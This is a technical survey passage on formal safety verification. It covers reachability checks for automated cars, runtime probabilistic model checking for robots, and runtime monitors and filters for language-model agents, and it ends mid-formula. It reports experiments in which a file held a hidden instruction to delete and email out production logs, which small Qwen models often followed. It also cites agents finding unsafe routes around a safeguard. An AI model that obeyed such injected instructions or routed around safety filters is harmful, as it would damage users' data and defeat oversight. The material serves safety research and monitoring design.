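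The computation was also too slow for emergencies. If a child steps into the street, the check must finish within about 0.1 s, which Althoff and Dolan could not yet achieve. They proposed verifying a few typical evasive manoeuvres in advance and storing the results. Gruber and Althoff later developed a version that quickly returns a rough result and refines it if time allows.

### When the predicted regions block the road

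The most common objection to set-based prediction is that it makes a car too cautious. In the example above, the region for a single law-abiding car is 94 m long after five seconds, and it also spreads sideways. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane is 0.85 m from the line, and accelerating sideways at 8 m/s², it could cross that line in less than half a second. On a motorway, where lane changes are legal, the regions of neighbouring cars therefore soon extend into the automated car's lane. Pek and colleagues acknowledge that over long horizons the regions can cover the whole drivable area, so no plan would pass.

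The planner plans far ahead based on what other road users will probably do, but Pek and Althoff verify only the short first part of that plan and the fallback attached to it. They start the fallback as late as possible, at what they call the time-to-react. This is the last moment on the intended path from which a safe evasive manoeuvre is still certain to exist. The program finds it by computing an early and a late bound and repeatedly halving the interval between them.

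Checking only a short horizon does not guarantee that the car can complete a manoeuvre. When the car pulls out to overtake, the check has shown that it can abandon the manoeuvre safely, but not that it will get past. Starting the fallback as late as possible reduces the number of interruptions, but can make the braking harder when an interruption occurs.

*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020) tested this design in critical urban scenarios recorded in real traffic. The check and its fallbacks formed a safety layer beneath an ordinary motion planner. In one experiment, the planner took no account of other road users, but the car still carried out only safe trajectories because the safety layer replaced unsafe plans with fallbacks.

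The evaluation used a simulated car. According to *The accident preventers* (2020), a news article from the Technical University of Munich, the researchers built a virtual test environment from data that an autonomous vehicle had collected while driving through the city. The software predicted traffic three to six seconds ahead. Althoff reported that it prevented accidents without reducing driving performance, but the article doesn't give a figure for how often the fallback took over. BMW funded part of the research.

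Pek and Althoff also tested their version of the method on the road in a BMW 7-series. In some tests, they generated random steering and acceleration commands to create dangerous situations. They used recorded urban traffic, not the road tests, to study how often the safety layer intervenes, and concluded that it did not make the car overly conservative.

### A language model proposes, reachability analysis filters

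The check does not depend on how a plan was produced, so the planner can be an unverified program. *SANDRA* (Lin, Illing and Althoff, 2025) applies this to large language models, which can reason about traffic in general terms but sometimes output false information and model a car's motion poorly.

The system first describes the scene in words, including the lanes, the car's speed and the vehicles nearby. The language model then ranks three actions from best to worst. Each of the twelve possible actions combines a speed command (keep, accelerate, decelerate or stop) with a lane choice (stay, left or right). A translator turns each ranked action into a formula in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what holds over time. "Accelerate", for example, becomes "at every moment up to the horizon, acceleration is above 0.2 m/s²". The verifier tries the actions in order and accepts the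 first that passes. If none passes, or the model responds too late, the car carries out a fail-safe trajectory.

Lin and colleagues describe a car travelling at 7.7 m/s at a German junction with traffic lights. The user had told it to drive faster. GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, first suggested accelerating into the right-hand lane, but the verifier found that after 2.4 s the car would have no collision-free position left. The second suggestion, to hold speed in the right-hand lane, also failed. The third, to slow down and stay in lane, passed, but it failed when Lin and colleagues also required the car to obey traffic rules. The car was going too fast to keep a safe distance without braking abruptly, which another rule forbids without good reason. It therefore followed its fail-safe trajectory and stopped.

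The reachable set has a different purpose here than in the Cadillac tests. Althoff and Dolan fixed a plan and computed everywhere that errors might push the car, so any overlap meant failure. Lin and colleagues compute every state that the car could choose to reach while performing the action and avoiding other vehicles, and they reject the action if no such state remains. Over-approximating the set is no longer cautious, because the set might then contain only states that a real car could never reach. An empty set still proves that the action cannot be done safely, but to prove that the car is safe, the system has to rely on the fail-safe trajectory, which it computes in parallel.

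Lin and colleagues ran the system in a motorway simulator and compared it with DiLu, an earlier driving agent that relies on language models without formal verification. Each configuration had 30 six-second runs per traffic setting. The table gives the results on a four-lane road, first in lighter and then in denser traffic.

| System | Runs without a collision | Average distance in completed runs | Time steps spent in fail-safe braking |
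|---|---|---|---|
| DiLu | 93.3% / 53.3% | 116.5 / 94.8 m | none available |
| SanDRA, others do the most likely thing | 83.3% / 73.3% | 114.4 / 93.7 m | 6.5% / 6.8% |
| SanDRA, others may do anything lawful | 100% / 100% | 113.6 / 88.6 m | 3.8% / 7.4% |
| SanDRA, others may do anything lawful and the car must obey traffic rules | 100% / 100% | 85.6 / 70.1 m | 25.9% / 26.9% |

In this test, allowing for everything that other road users might do reduced the distance travelled only slightly compared with DiLu, by about 2% in lighter traffic and 7% in denser traffic. Only the versions that did this avoided every collision in both settings. The rules imposed on the car itself caused the large loss of distance. Most runs began with the car too close to the vehicle in front, so it had to brake hard before it could do anything else.

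This answer to the charge of overcaution has two caveats. The set-based check covered only the next 1.6 s, while the check based on likely behaviour covered 3 s, and a longer horizon would have produced larger regions. The car also braked more abruptly. In lighter traffic, it followed the rule against unnecessary hard braking in 16.2 of 30 time steps on average, while DiLu followed it in 24.4 of the 27.7 steps before a collision or the end of the run.

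The language model is too slow to answer in every planning cycle. The simulated car made a new decision every 0.2 s. Verification took 0.033 s on average, but GPT-4o took 5.56 s to answer, and a version of Qwen3, a small model running locally, took 0.67 s. Verifying all twelve combinations in random order, with no language model, was faster than waiting for either model's answer. The language model is therefore useful only if it chooses better among the safe actions, for instance by following a passenger's wishes. All of these tests used simulation or recorded data, and Lin and colleagues leave trials on a research vehicle for later.

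### Learning how a particular driver behaves

In the worst case, every driver brakes and swerves as hard as the tyres permit, which most drivers hardly ever do. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) replaces the tyre limit with one that the car learns for each nearby driver as it drives.

Their program records the other vehicle's accelerations along and across the road and draws the smallest ellipse that contains them. It then predicts the vehicle's positions by assuming that its accelerations will stay within that ellipse. If a new acceleration falls outside, the program enlarges the ellipse to include it. The program starts with a deliberate underestimate of ±0.2 m/s² along the road and ±0.1 m/s² across it. Over the planner's horizon of 4 s, an uncertainty of ±0.2 m/s² changes the vehicle's predicted position by at most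 1.6 m either way, while ±3 m/s² changes it by up to 24 m.

The car also plans two trajectories at once. One assumes that other vehicles will hold their speed, and the other must avoid all the predicted regions. The two are identical for the first 0.4 s, so the car can drive efficiently and still take the cautious trajectory when it replans.

Yang and colleagues compared this planner with simpler versions of it in dense motorway traffic, using recorded data in which another vehicle cuts in.

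| Assumption about other drivers | Collision rate | Mean speed | Smallest distance to another vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| they hold their speed | 27.27% | 19.86 m/s | 0.31 m |
| they may accelerate or brake by up to 3 m/s² | 0% | 15.75 m/s | 6.53 m |
| they stay within the limits learned so far | 0% | 19.31 m/s | 1.48 m |

The car drove 23% faster with learned limits than under the worst-case assumption, and nearly as fast as the version that ignored uncertainty. The evidence is thin, however. A collision rate of 27.27% would fit three collisions in eleven runs, which would be too few to assess rare events. Yang and colleagues also tried the planner on one-tenth-scale model cars.

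The car gives up protection against a driver's first unexpectedly harsh manoeuvre. A driver who has been gentle for a minute may brake hard at any time, and the learned limits do not include such braking until it happens. The formal guarantee for normal driving therefore holds only if no driver exceeds the learned limits within the planning horizon. Designers could start with worst-case limits instead, as Yang and colleagues point out, but the method would then gain nothing because the ellipse never shrinks.

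### Road users out of sight

Overcaution is harder to avoid when part of the road is hidden from the car's sensors, because the check must allow for vehicles that may not exist. Ignoring them is dangerous. Nyberg and colleagues cite three collisions between October 2023 and April 2024 involving driverless cars run by Waymo, an American robotaxi company. In one, a bus had hidden a car; in another, a delivery truck had hidden a cyclist; and in the third, an SUV had hidden a turning vehicle. The injuries were minor, and the reports did not assign blame.

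Nyberg and colleagues simulated a car driving at about 15 m/s towards the crest of a hill, where its view shrinks from 50 m to 15 m. It can brake at 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 s, so it needs about 25.5 m to stop from 15 m/s. To be able to stop within the 15 m it can see, it has to slow to about 11 m/s.

They compared three planners. The first did not account for hidden vehicles, so the car kept its speed and could not stop in time when a stationary vehicle appeared behind the crest. The second added a safety check that accounted for hidden vehicles. The car drove as before for two seconds, then the check triggered emergency braking, whether or not there was a vehicle behind the crest. If the road was clear, the car then accelerated sharply until the check restricted it again. The third planner accounted for how the car's view would change along the way and kept only plans that would still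 leave a safe fallback later. The car slowed down early and smoothly, and could still stop for the hidden vehicle.

Some of a safety check's apparent overcaution therefore comes from a planner that ignores the check. A car cannot safely cross the crest at full speed, but a planner that accounts for the check can avoid the emergency braking. This planner needs more computation, because it has to run reachability analysis for future points along many candidate plans as well as for the current state. The experiment was also simple, with a single lane, changes of speed only, and perfect detection of everything in view.

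### From test vehicles to production cars

The full-size cars in these studies, the Cadillac in Pittsburgh and the BMW in Germany, were test vehicles. BMW has provided funding, and Ford has collaborated with the Technical University of Munich (TUM) on a research project. TUM's *Formal Methods for Active Trajectory Verification* describes the Ford project, which uses the same combination of a short verified stretch and a fail-safe trajectory. None of these projects documents a production vehicle that runs a set-based check before each manoeuvre.

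## How is the chance of failure recomputed as conditions change?

A planner can reject every manoeuvre that might end in a collision, but it cannot rule out a sensor failure. Engineers set a limit on the probability of such failures and use probabilistic model checking to calculate whether the system stays within it. The transition probabilities used in that calculation change when a sensor wears out or a service becomes unreliable, so a result from before deployment may no longer hold. In runtime quantitative verification, the software observes the system, updates the probabilities in the model, recalculates the chance of failure, and changes the system's configuration if a requirement is no longer met.

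### A mission that can fail at any step

The usual model is a Markov chain, which has a finite set of states and, for each state, the probability of moving to each other state or staying put in the next step. These probabilities depend only on the current state, not on how the system got there (the Markov property).

Suppose a robot's mission has three states: running, succeeded and failed. In each step, a running mission succeeds with probability 0.10, fails with probability p, and otherwise continues. The requirement in words is that the chance of the mission ever failing must be at most 2%. In probabilistic computation tree logic, a notation for such requirements, it is

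P≤0.02 [ F failed ],

where F means "eventually".

Let f be the chance that a running mission eventually fails. In the next step, it fails with probability p or keeps running with probability 0.90 − p, in which case its chance of failure is again f. So f = p + (0.90 − p)f, which gives f = p/(p + 0.10). A larger chain has one such equation for each state, and a model checker solves them together.

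Nobody knows p exactly, so the engineers start with an estimate and correct it as the robot works. A Beta(1, 999) distribution is a convenient starting point, with a mean of 1/1000 and the same weight as 1,000 observed steps with one failure. After k failures in n further steps, the mean becomes (1 + k)/(1000 + n).

| Observations | Estimate of p | Chance of eventual failure | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
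| none yet | 0.0010 | 0.0099 | safe |
| 1 failure in 200 steps | 0.0017 | 0.016 | safe |
| 2 failures in 200 steps | 0.0025 | 0.024 | not shown to be safe |
| 4 failures in 200 steps | 0.0042 | 0.040 | not shown to be safe |

"Safe" has a weaker meaning here than in a set-based check. The computed chance is within the limit, but the mission may still fail.

The starting estimate strongly affects the result. Four failures in 200 steps is a rate of 0.02, which on its own would put the chance of eventual failure at 0.17 instead of 0.04. If the robot has become that unreliable, the updated model understates the risk by a factor of four. Engineers could give the starting estimate the weight of only 100 steps, but then a single failure in 200 steps would be enough to break the limit.

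A single number also does not show how uncertain the estimate is. Under the Beta(1, 999) distribution, there is a 5% chance that p is above 0.003, which would make the chance of failure at least 0.029. An engineer who wanted 95% confidence that the requirement holds would not have let the robot start.

### The case for verifying at runtime

Calinescu, Ghezzi and colleagues (2012), in *Self-Adaptive Software Needs Quantitative Verification at Runtime*, argue for this method in software that reconfigures itself. They write what engineers need to prove as S, D ⊨ R, meaning that the requirements R hold if the system follows its specification S and the environment satisfies the assumptions D. Traditionally, when D turns out to be wrong, engineers return the software to development and change S. A system that must run without interruption cannot wait for that. Calinescu and colleagues therefore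 propose that the system itself replace D with an updated D′, check whether S, D′ ⊨ R still holds, and look for a new specification S′ if it does not.

One example is a medical service that analyses patients' data and raises an alarm after 12% of successful analyses. One requirement is that the chance of an analysis being followed by a failed alarm must be at most 0.005. This happens when the analysis succeeds, its result calls for an alarm, and the alarm fails. If the alarm service fails at rate x and the analysis service at rate y, the chance is (1 − y) × 0.12 × x. With x = 0.04 and y = 0.0015, it is 0.0048. This meets the requirement, but x = 0.042 would violate it. The system could then switch to another provider's alarm service, after checking that the new combination meets every requirement.

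The model can also reveal a problem before it appears in the part of the system that the requirement covers. For example, patients can trigger an alarm themselves. If one of those alarms fails, the estimate of x rises, and the requirement about analyses may no longer hold even though no alarm has failed after an analysis. Calinescu and colleagues call this a predicted violation. If the failed alarm did follow an analysis, they call it a detected violation.

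Runtime verification proves results about the updated model, and D′ is an estimate, so their claim that it provides "irrefutable proof" that the new configuration is correct is too strong. In the robot example, the calculation is exact for any given p, but the verdict depends on how much weight the engineers gave to their first guess.

### An underwater vehicle with failing sensors

An underwater vehicle is a natural test case because it often cannot contact an operator during a mission. *UNDERSEA* (Gerasimou, Calinescu and colleagues, 2017) provides a simulated one for comparing methods of self-adaptation. The simulated vehicle carries three sensors that all measure the same property of the water, such as temperature or salinity. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (Calinescu, Weyns and colleagues, 2017) uses the same vehicle to test a full method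 for building self-adaptive systems.

Its controller chooses a speed and which sensors to switch on. It has to meet four requirements:

- The vehicle takes at least 20 sufficiently accurate readings per 10 m.
- The sensors use at most 120 J per 10 m.
- Among the configurations that satisfy both limits, the controller picks the one with the lowest cost, a weighted sum of energy use and travel time.
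- If it finds no suitable configuration within 2 s of a change, the vehicle stops.

Each sensor has its own continuous-time Markov chain, in which transitions occur at a given rate per second instead of with a given probability per step. Sensor 1 normally takes five readings per second, and sensors 2 and 3 take four each. Readings are less likely to be accurate when the vehicle moves faster. The model checker PRISM combines the three chains and computes the expected number of accurate readings and the expected energy use over 10 m.

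The controller runs a new check whenever a sensor's measured rate changes, rather than at fixed intervals. It uses PRISM to verify all 147 combinations of 21 speeds and seven sets of sensors. It starts with sensors 2 and 3 at 2.8 m/s, so the vehicle covers 10 m in 3.6 s and takes about 29 readings, enough to include 20 accurate ones. When sensor 3 drops to one reading per second, the same configuration would yield about 18 readings, of which only 13 would be accurate. The controller then switches to sensors 1 and 2 and raises the speed to 3.2 m/s, which gives about 28 readings.

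Calinescu and colleagues simulated 2,100 seconds with several such faults. They also calculated how many accurate readings the vehicle would have taken if it had kept its first configuration.

| Fault | Sensors the controller chose | Speed | Accurate readings per 10 m without adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| sensor 3 degrades | 1 and 2 | 3.2 m/s | 13 |
| sensor 2 degrades | 1 and 3 | 3.1 m/s | 15 |
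| sensors 2 and 3 degrade | 1 | 2.1 m/s | 7 |

After each recovery, the controller returned to the first configuration. To detect a recovery, it had to switch the degraded sensors on briefly and occasionally, because a sensor that is off provides no data for updating the model. Keeping all three sensors on would have provided enough readings but exceeded the energy limit.

The stopping rule is the fallback, and at the vehicle's top speed of 5 m/s it limits the distance travelled without a verified configuration to about 10 m. Because this rule must work even when the runtime check fails, Calinescu and colleagues verified it before deployment with a different model checker, UPPAAL. They also ran 120 experiments on vehicles with three to six sensors and random energy costs. The controller found a suitable configuration whenever one existed and otherwise stopped the vehicle.

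The formal requirement is weaker than its wording suggests because it sets a minimum for the expected number of accurate readings. A configuration that only just passes will therefore take fewer than 20 accurate readings on nearly half of all 10 m stretches. The experiments took place entirely in simulation, with known energy costs and a known relation between speed and accuracy, and only the sensor rates changed.

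### Failures that have not happened yet

A controller can estimate a sensor's rate within seconds, because the sensor takes several readings each second, but a catastrophic failure may never have happened. *Bayesian Learning for the Robust Verification of Autonomous Robots* (Zhao, Gerasimou and colleagues, 2023) uses a separate method for each case and applies both to a robot that inspects and repairs the underwater parts of offshore wind turbines.

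For regular events, they combine the starting estimate λ₀ of a rate with the observed rate. If n events have occurred in time t, the new estimate is

λ = t₀/(t + t₀) × λ₀ + t/(t + t₀) × n/t,

where t₀ is the length of observation that the starting estimate is worth. This is the continuous-time counterpart of the Beta update. The experts may disagree about λ₀ and t₀, so the method uses ranges for them and produces a range for λ.

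For an event that has never occurred, n is zero and the result depends almost entirely on the starting distribution. Engineers rarely know enough to justify a complete distribution. Zhao and colleagues require only partial knowledge, such as "we are 90% sure that the rate is at most 0.001 per hour", and compute bounds that hold for every distribution consistent with it. For this statement, their formulas put the upper bound on the estimated rate at 0.0051 per hour after 10 hours without a failure and 0.0015 after 100 hours. From 1,000 failure-free hours on, the bound stays at 0.0011, because the statement allows the rate to be exactly 0.001.

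The model checker then uses ranges of rates to calculate a range for a result such as the chance of completing the mission. A conservative controller can accept a configuration only if the whole range satisfies the requirement. Zhao and colleagues point out that these ranges matter because the calculation can amplify small errors in the estimates.

Evidence from real missions is scarcer. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2018) demonstrated an earlier version with data from a real deployment of underwater vehicles. For the nuclear inspection robot in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, PRISM has so far been used only to analyse the design, and the runtime phase is still a proposal.

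### Learning the chain from an agent's past runs

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly chooses an action, such as calling a software tool, and receives the result. Engineers can estimate its transition probabilities from past runs, but can't derive them from a data sheet. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) learns a Markov chain from recorded runs, or traces, and uses it to calculate the chance of failure from the agent's current state.

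A few true-or-false statements describe each situation. For a household robot, these could be "the stove is on", "the agent is in the kitchen" and "the agent has been away for longer than the time limit". Each combination of true and false values is an abstract state, so three statements give at most eight. The unsafe state is the one in which the stove is on and the agent has been out of the kitchen for too long.

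The program then counts how often the agent moved from each state to every other state. In one set of traces, the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off 184 times and turned the stove on next on 31 of those occasions, which gives a probability of 16.85%. For household tasks, the program also adds one to the count of every possible move, so that a move missing from the traces does not get a probability of zero.

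While the agent works, the program determines the agent's current abstract state and uses PRISM to compute the probability that the agent will never reach an unsafe state from there. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the program either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. The warning names the safety rule, the current state and the risky transition. For example, if the stove is on and the probability of staying safe is 0.86 when θ is 0.9, the program can warn the agent, which can then turn the stove off before it leaves.

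ProbGuard keeps its learned probabilities fixed during operation and updates only the state from which it calculates, whereas the underwater vehicle's controller updates its model when a sensor changes. If a developer replaces the language model, the chain still describes the old agent until someone records new traces.

Wang and colleagues also give a "probably approximately correct" statistical bound. With enough traces, the computed probability is within ε of the true one with confidence 1 − δ. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the household tasks need between 530 and about 100,000 traces. A driving task needs 185 to 1,016, but only if the program drops the added counts and accepts a narrower guarantee. The experiments used 30 traces per task, so the bound applies to none of their results. Even with enough traces, an error of 0.1 is large for a safety limit, since the true probability could be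 0.85 when the computed one is 0.95.

The household tests used an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024.

| Response to a predicted risk | Threshold θ | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| stop the agent | 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| stop the agent | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| stop the agent | 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| stop the agent | 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
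| warn the agent | 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevents 94% of unsafe runs but loses 82% of completed tasks. Warning the agent instead preserves most completed tasks, but one run in seven is still unsafe because the agent can ignore the warning or respond badly to it.

The driving tests used Apollo, a driving system without a language model, in simulation. At a threshold of θ = 0.3, the monitor raised no false alarms on safe runs and warned before every violation, up to 15.8 s ahead, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second ahead. At θ = 0.7, the longest warning increased to 38.7 s, but the monitor raised an alarm on every safe run. Each check took about 100 ms in the driving tests and under 50 ms in the household tests, where the program looked up results it had computed in advance.

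### A bound for whichever model is in control

In *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Baheri and Wei (2026) place a filter between the agent and its tools. They calculate the risk for the worst choices the filter allows rather than trying to predict what the agent will do.

Their abstract states also consist of true-or-false statements, such as "the agent has write access". For every state and type of tool call, logs of earlier runs show how often each next state followed. The true probabilities may differ from these frequencies, so the method considers every set of probabilities within a certain distance of them. This distance shrinks as the logs grow. Suppose a call has two possible outcomes, one of them harmful, and the harmful one never occurred in 4,000 logged uses. If the method has to cover 100 combinations of state and call at 95% confidence,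 it still allows for up to a 3.2% chance of harm. If a combination has too few logged uses, the method allows for any outcome that the engineers have listed as possible.

The calculation works backwards from the end of the task. With no calls left, the risk V₀ is 1 in an unsafe state and 0 in all others. With k calls left, the risk in any other state s is

Vₖ(s) = max over a, max over q, of Σ q(s′) Vₖ₋₁(s′),

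where a is any call that the filter permits in s, q is any set of probabilities that the logs leave open, and the sum runs over the possible next states s′. If the risk at the start of the task is above the limit, the program forbids one more call in one state and calculates again. This always ends with an acceptable filter, because halting is permitted in every state and carries no risk.

The result holds for every agent behind the filter, however it chooses its calls, so developers can replace the language model without redoing the calculation, as long as the tools, the permissions and the definition of harm stay the same. The filter only has to look up which calls it permits in the current state.

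Baheri and Wei first tested the bound on a small grid where they knew the true probabilities. They built 200 filters from separate sets of logs, and the true risk was below the calculated bound every time. With the larger logs, the bound averaged 0.074 and the true worst-case risk averaged 0.008, so the bound was about nine times the true risk.

They then built a simulated file system in which an agent must obtain confirmation before it changes a file in a protected directory. The logs came from 4,000 runs of a scripted agent that never did anything dangerous. A filter that used the logged frequencies as probabilities gave dangers absent from the logs a probability of zero. It therefore certified a risk of zero and forbade nothing, and an adversarial agent caused harm every time. The robust filter forbade 4.2% of the combinations of state and call, and the same kind of adversary caused no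 harm. ProbGuard's driving version also gives unseen transitions a probability of zero, because it omits the added counts.

The same filter then controlled small Qwen2.5 language models. In 39 of each model's 150 runs, a file contained a hidden instruction to delete the production logs and email them out. The table shows the results when each model always chose its most likely answer.

| Agent | Unsafe runs without / with the filter | Successful runs without / with the filter |
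|---|---|---|
| scripted agent | 0% / 0% | 99.3% / 99.3% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion parameters | 70.7% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion parameters | 78.7% / 0% | 3.3% / 38.7% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion parameters | 20.7% / 0% | 55.3% / 55.3% |

The 3-billion-parameter model succeeded more often with the filter. It tended to change permissions before it had confirmation, and when the filter blocked that call and prompted the model again, the model went back to get confirmation. None of the 1,050 runs across seven agents ended in harm, so the average rate of harm is below 0.29% with 95% confidence.

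The guarantee assumes that halting is always safe, which is plausible for a file system. But a household agent that halts outside the kitchen with the stove on causes the danger that ProbGuard's rule describes.

### What a few states leave out

A sensor's future depends on little more than its current rate, but a language-model agent chooses its next action based on everything it has read so far. A single sentence in a file can change its plan, so two agents in the same abstract state may do very different things next.

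For example, the 7-billion-parameter model always began by reading a file. Without the filter, it caused harm in 31 of the 39 runs with a hidden instruction and in none of the other 111. A Markov chain learned from these runs, with no state for "has read a malicious instruction", would put the risk after the first step at about 21% in every run. The actual rate was 79% in runs with a hidden instruction and zero in the others. The 21% average also depends on how often attacks occurred in the traces, and an attacker can change that frequency.

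In *SafetyDrift*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tested whether an agent's current state is enough to predict its next one. They recorded 357 runs of an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and sorted every step into one of five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated", according to the data the agent had accessed, the tools it had used and whether its actions could be undone. The current level alone predicted the next one correctly in 75.3% of cases. Adding the previous level raised this to 81.6%, and adding the one before that raised it to 83.6%. A statistical test rejected the Markov property, which holds when the next level depends only on the current one. Even so, a monitor that used only the current level and one that used two levels both caught 94.7% of the violations in the test runs and raised false alarms on 11.8% of the safe runs.

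That result supports the simple chain less than it seems to, because the type of task accounts for almost all of it. All 100 runs of communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 runs in system administration and debugging did. A rule that flagged every communication and data-handling task from the start, without any Markov chain, would catch 97% of violations, with false alarms on 12% of safe runs.

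The type of task also changes what a risk level means. An agent at the "mild" level has an 85% chance of a violation within five steps in a communication task, but less than 5% in system administration. When one chain covers all tasks, the chance at the "mild" level is 46%, higher than the 30% at the "critical" level. Dhodapkar and Pishori therefore fit a separate chain to each type of task. This accounts for task type, but other variables may still be missing.

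The filter of Baheri and Wei avoids part of this difficulty. Its bound covers the worst choice the agent is permitted to make, so the agent's memory and the text it has read do not affect the bound. The filter still assumes that the environment's response to a call depends only on the current abstract state and the call. This assumption is easier to defend for a file system than for an agent, but the statements and the types of call must still capture everything relevant to harm. For example, whether an email leaks private data depends on its text. The classifier that Dhodapkar and Pishori use identifies the tool but cannot inspect the content, so it cannot detect whether the agent removed the private details before sending the email.

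Baheri and Wei also calculate how much a small error in this assumption could raise the bound on the risk. If the probabilities of the next state can vary with the earlier history by up to η, the bound over T calls rises by at most Tη/2. Their file-system tasks have up to 10 calls and a risk limit of 0.05, so η has to be below 0.01 to keep the increase alone below the limit. With 200 calls, η would have to be below 0.0005. They measured a variation of 0.08 in the logs, which would add 0.4 to the bound. Chance alone could have produced a value as high as 0.20, so the measurement is not evidence that the probabilities really depend on the earlier history, but it also doesn't show that η is below 0.01.

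When Baheri and Wei deliberately removed the statement about confirmation, their test detected the mistake, showing that the earlier history mattered in four of the seven combinations with enough data. But logs contain only situations that have already occurred, and Baheri and Wei conclude that the test "can refute a predicate set, never certify one".

Another option is to take away the agent's memory. In *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025), the language model receives only a description of the current state each time it acts. Its choices then form a true Markov chain on the modelled task, and the model checker Storm can verify that chain without assumptions about history. These agents generally performed worse than ones trained by reinforcement learning, and the method does not apply to an agent that has to remember a conversation.

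The wider evidence on language-model agents is still thin. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 studies in *Toward Safe LLM Agents* and gave seven of the field's nine main claims the lowest rating for certainty, because each rests on one or two studies in narrow domains. In one of the studies, a safeguard blocked 94% of unsafe actions, yet in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Baheri and Wei's bound covers every route that their abstract states can represent, but not a harmful route that the engineers left out of the model.

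## How does a surrogate model choose which uncertain scenarios to check?

The underwater vehicle's controller could verify all 147 of its configurations after every change, but a car in traffic faces far more possibilities. If each of ten nearby vehicles may keep its lane, move left or move right, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, not counting how hard the drivers might brake. A car that has 0.1 s for its check and needs 10 ms per simulation can simulate only ten of these combinations.

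A set-based check covers all the combinations at once, but it needs equations that a program can use to propagate sets. When part of a system is a black box, such as a supplier's controller, engineers may have only a simulator and have to choose which scenarios to run. A surrogate model, trained on the scenarios already simulated, can guide that choice by predicting how the others would end. The program can then simulate those whose outcomes are still uncertain.

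### A prediction and its uncertainty

The surrogate is usually a Gaussian process. Each simulation produces a safety margin, such as the smallest distance to another car minus the required distance. The system passes if the margin is positive and fails if it is negative. For any scenario that hasn't been simulated, the Gaussian process gives a normal distribution for the true margin, with mean m (the predicted margin) and standard deviation s (the uncertainty).

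Both numbers come from a kernel, a function that sets how strongly the margins of two scenarios are correlated. The correlation normally weakens as the scenarios become less alike. Suppose the only uncertain quantity is how hard the car in front brakes, and one simulation at 4 m/s² gave a margin of 4 m. Before any simulation, the engineers assumed an average margin of zero with a standard deviation of 5 m. They also chose a length scale of 2 m/s², so the correlation between the simulated scenario and one whose braking differs by d is ρ = exp(−d²/8). The predicted margin in metres is then m = 4ρ, with a standard deviation of s = 5√(1 − ρ²).

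| Braking of the car in front | Predicted margin m | Uncertainty s |
|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² (simulated) | 4.0 m | 0 m |
| 5 m/s² | 3.5 m | 2.4 m |
| 6 m/s² | 2.4 m | 4.0 m |
| 8 m/s² | 0.5 m | 4.95 m |

At 8 m/s², the single simulation has almost no influence, and the prediction is close to the engineers' starting assumption. With more simulations, let y be the list of their margins, K the matrix of covariances between them, k the list of their covariances with the new scenario, and k₀ the variance before any data (25 m² here). Then

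m = kᵀK⁻¹y and s² = k₀ − kᵀK⁻¹k.

The program starts with a few simulations spread over the range of scenarios and fits the Gaussian process to them. It then scores every untried scenario, runs the one with the best score, and refits the model with the result included. It stops when it reaches its limit on time or simulations, or when no scenario is still uncertain. When the aim is to find the worst case, engineers call this loop Bayesian optimisation. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) describes it as a natural choice when each simulation takes a lot of time or computing power.

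### Three rules and three different choices

The score depends on the selection rule. Suppose three scenarios remain and there is time to run one.

| Scenario | Predicted margin m | Uncertainty s | m divided by s | Implied chance of failure | Rule that selects it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 m | 3 m | 2 | 0.02 | largest uncertainty |
| B | 0.5 m | 0.4 m | 1.25 | 0.11 | smallest margin |
| C | 1 m | 2 m | 0.5 | 0.31 | smallest \|m\|/s |

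The chance of failure is the probability that the true margin is below zero, or Φ(−m/s), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

Choosing the scenario with the largest uncertainty spreads the simulations evenly over the range. This is useful at the start, when the model has little data, but it selects A, which will almost certainly pass. Choosing the smallest margin refines the model where it already predicts a near miss. This selects B, whose margin is small but fairly well known, so a simulation would probably confirm the prediction. C has the most doubtful outcome, so running it is the best way to learn whether a scenario passes or fails.

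Checking the scenario with the smallest |m|/s first suits an engineer who wants to map the boundary between passing and failing, but not a car that has to decide whether to continue. Consider a scenario D with m = −4 m and s = 1 m. Its chance of failure is nearly 1, but its ratio is 4, so this rule would leave it until last. That order works for the engineer because D's outcome is hardly in doubt. The car should run D first, since one confirmed failure is enough to decide against continuing.

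*Probabilistic Metamodels for an Efficient Characterization of Complex Driving Scenarios* (Winkelmann, Kohlhoff et al., 2021) distinguishes three tasks, roughly as follows. Finding one failure only requires the surrogate model to rank scenarios correctly. Locating the boundary between safe and failing scenarios requires precise predictions over a larger region. Estimating the overall chance of failure is the most demanding, because the model has to represent every cluster of failures, and its stated uncertainties should match how often it is wrong.

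### Mapping a controller's weak spots before deployment

Most research on these rules tests a controller before deployment, when engineers can afford hundreds or thousands of simulations. An early example is Quindlen, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Closed-Loop Statistical Verification of Stochastic Nonlinear Systems Subject to Parametric Uncertainties*. They extended their earlier method to systems in which the same scenario can end differently each time, for instance because of turbulence. Their surrogate predicts the chance that a run will pass, and their selection rule picks the scenario where one more run would most reduce the uncertainty about that chance. Apart from a constant factor, the score is

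exp(−m²/ε²) × s⁴/(s² + ε²),

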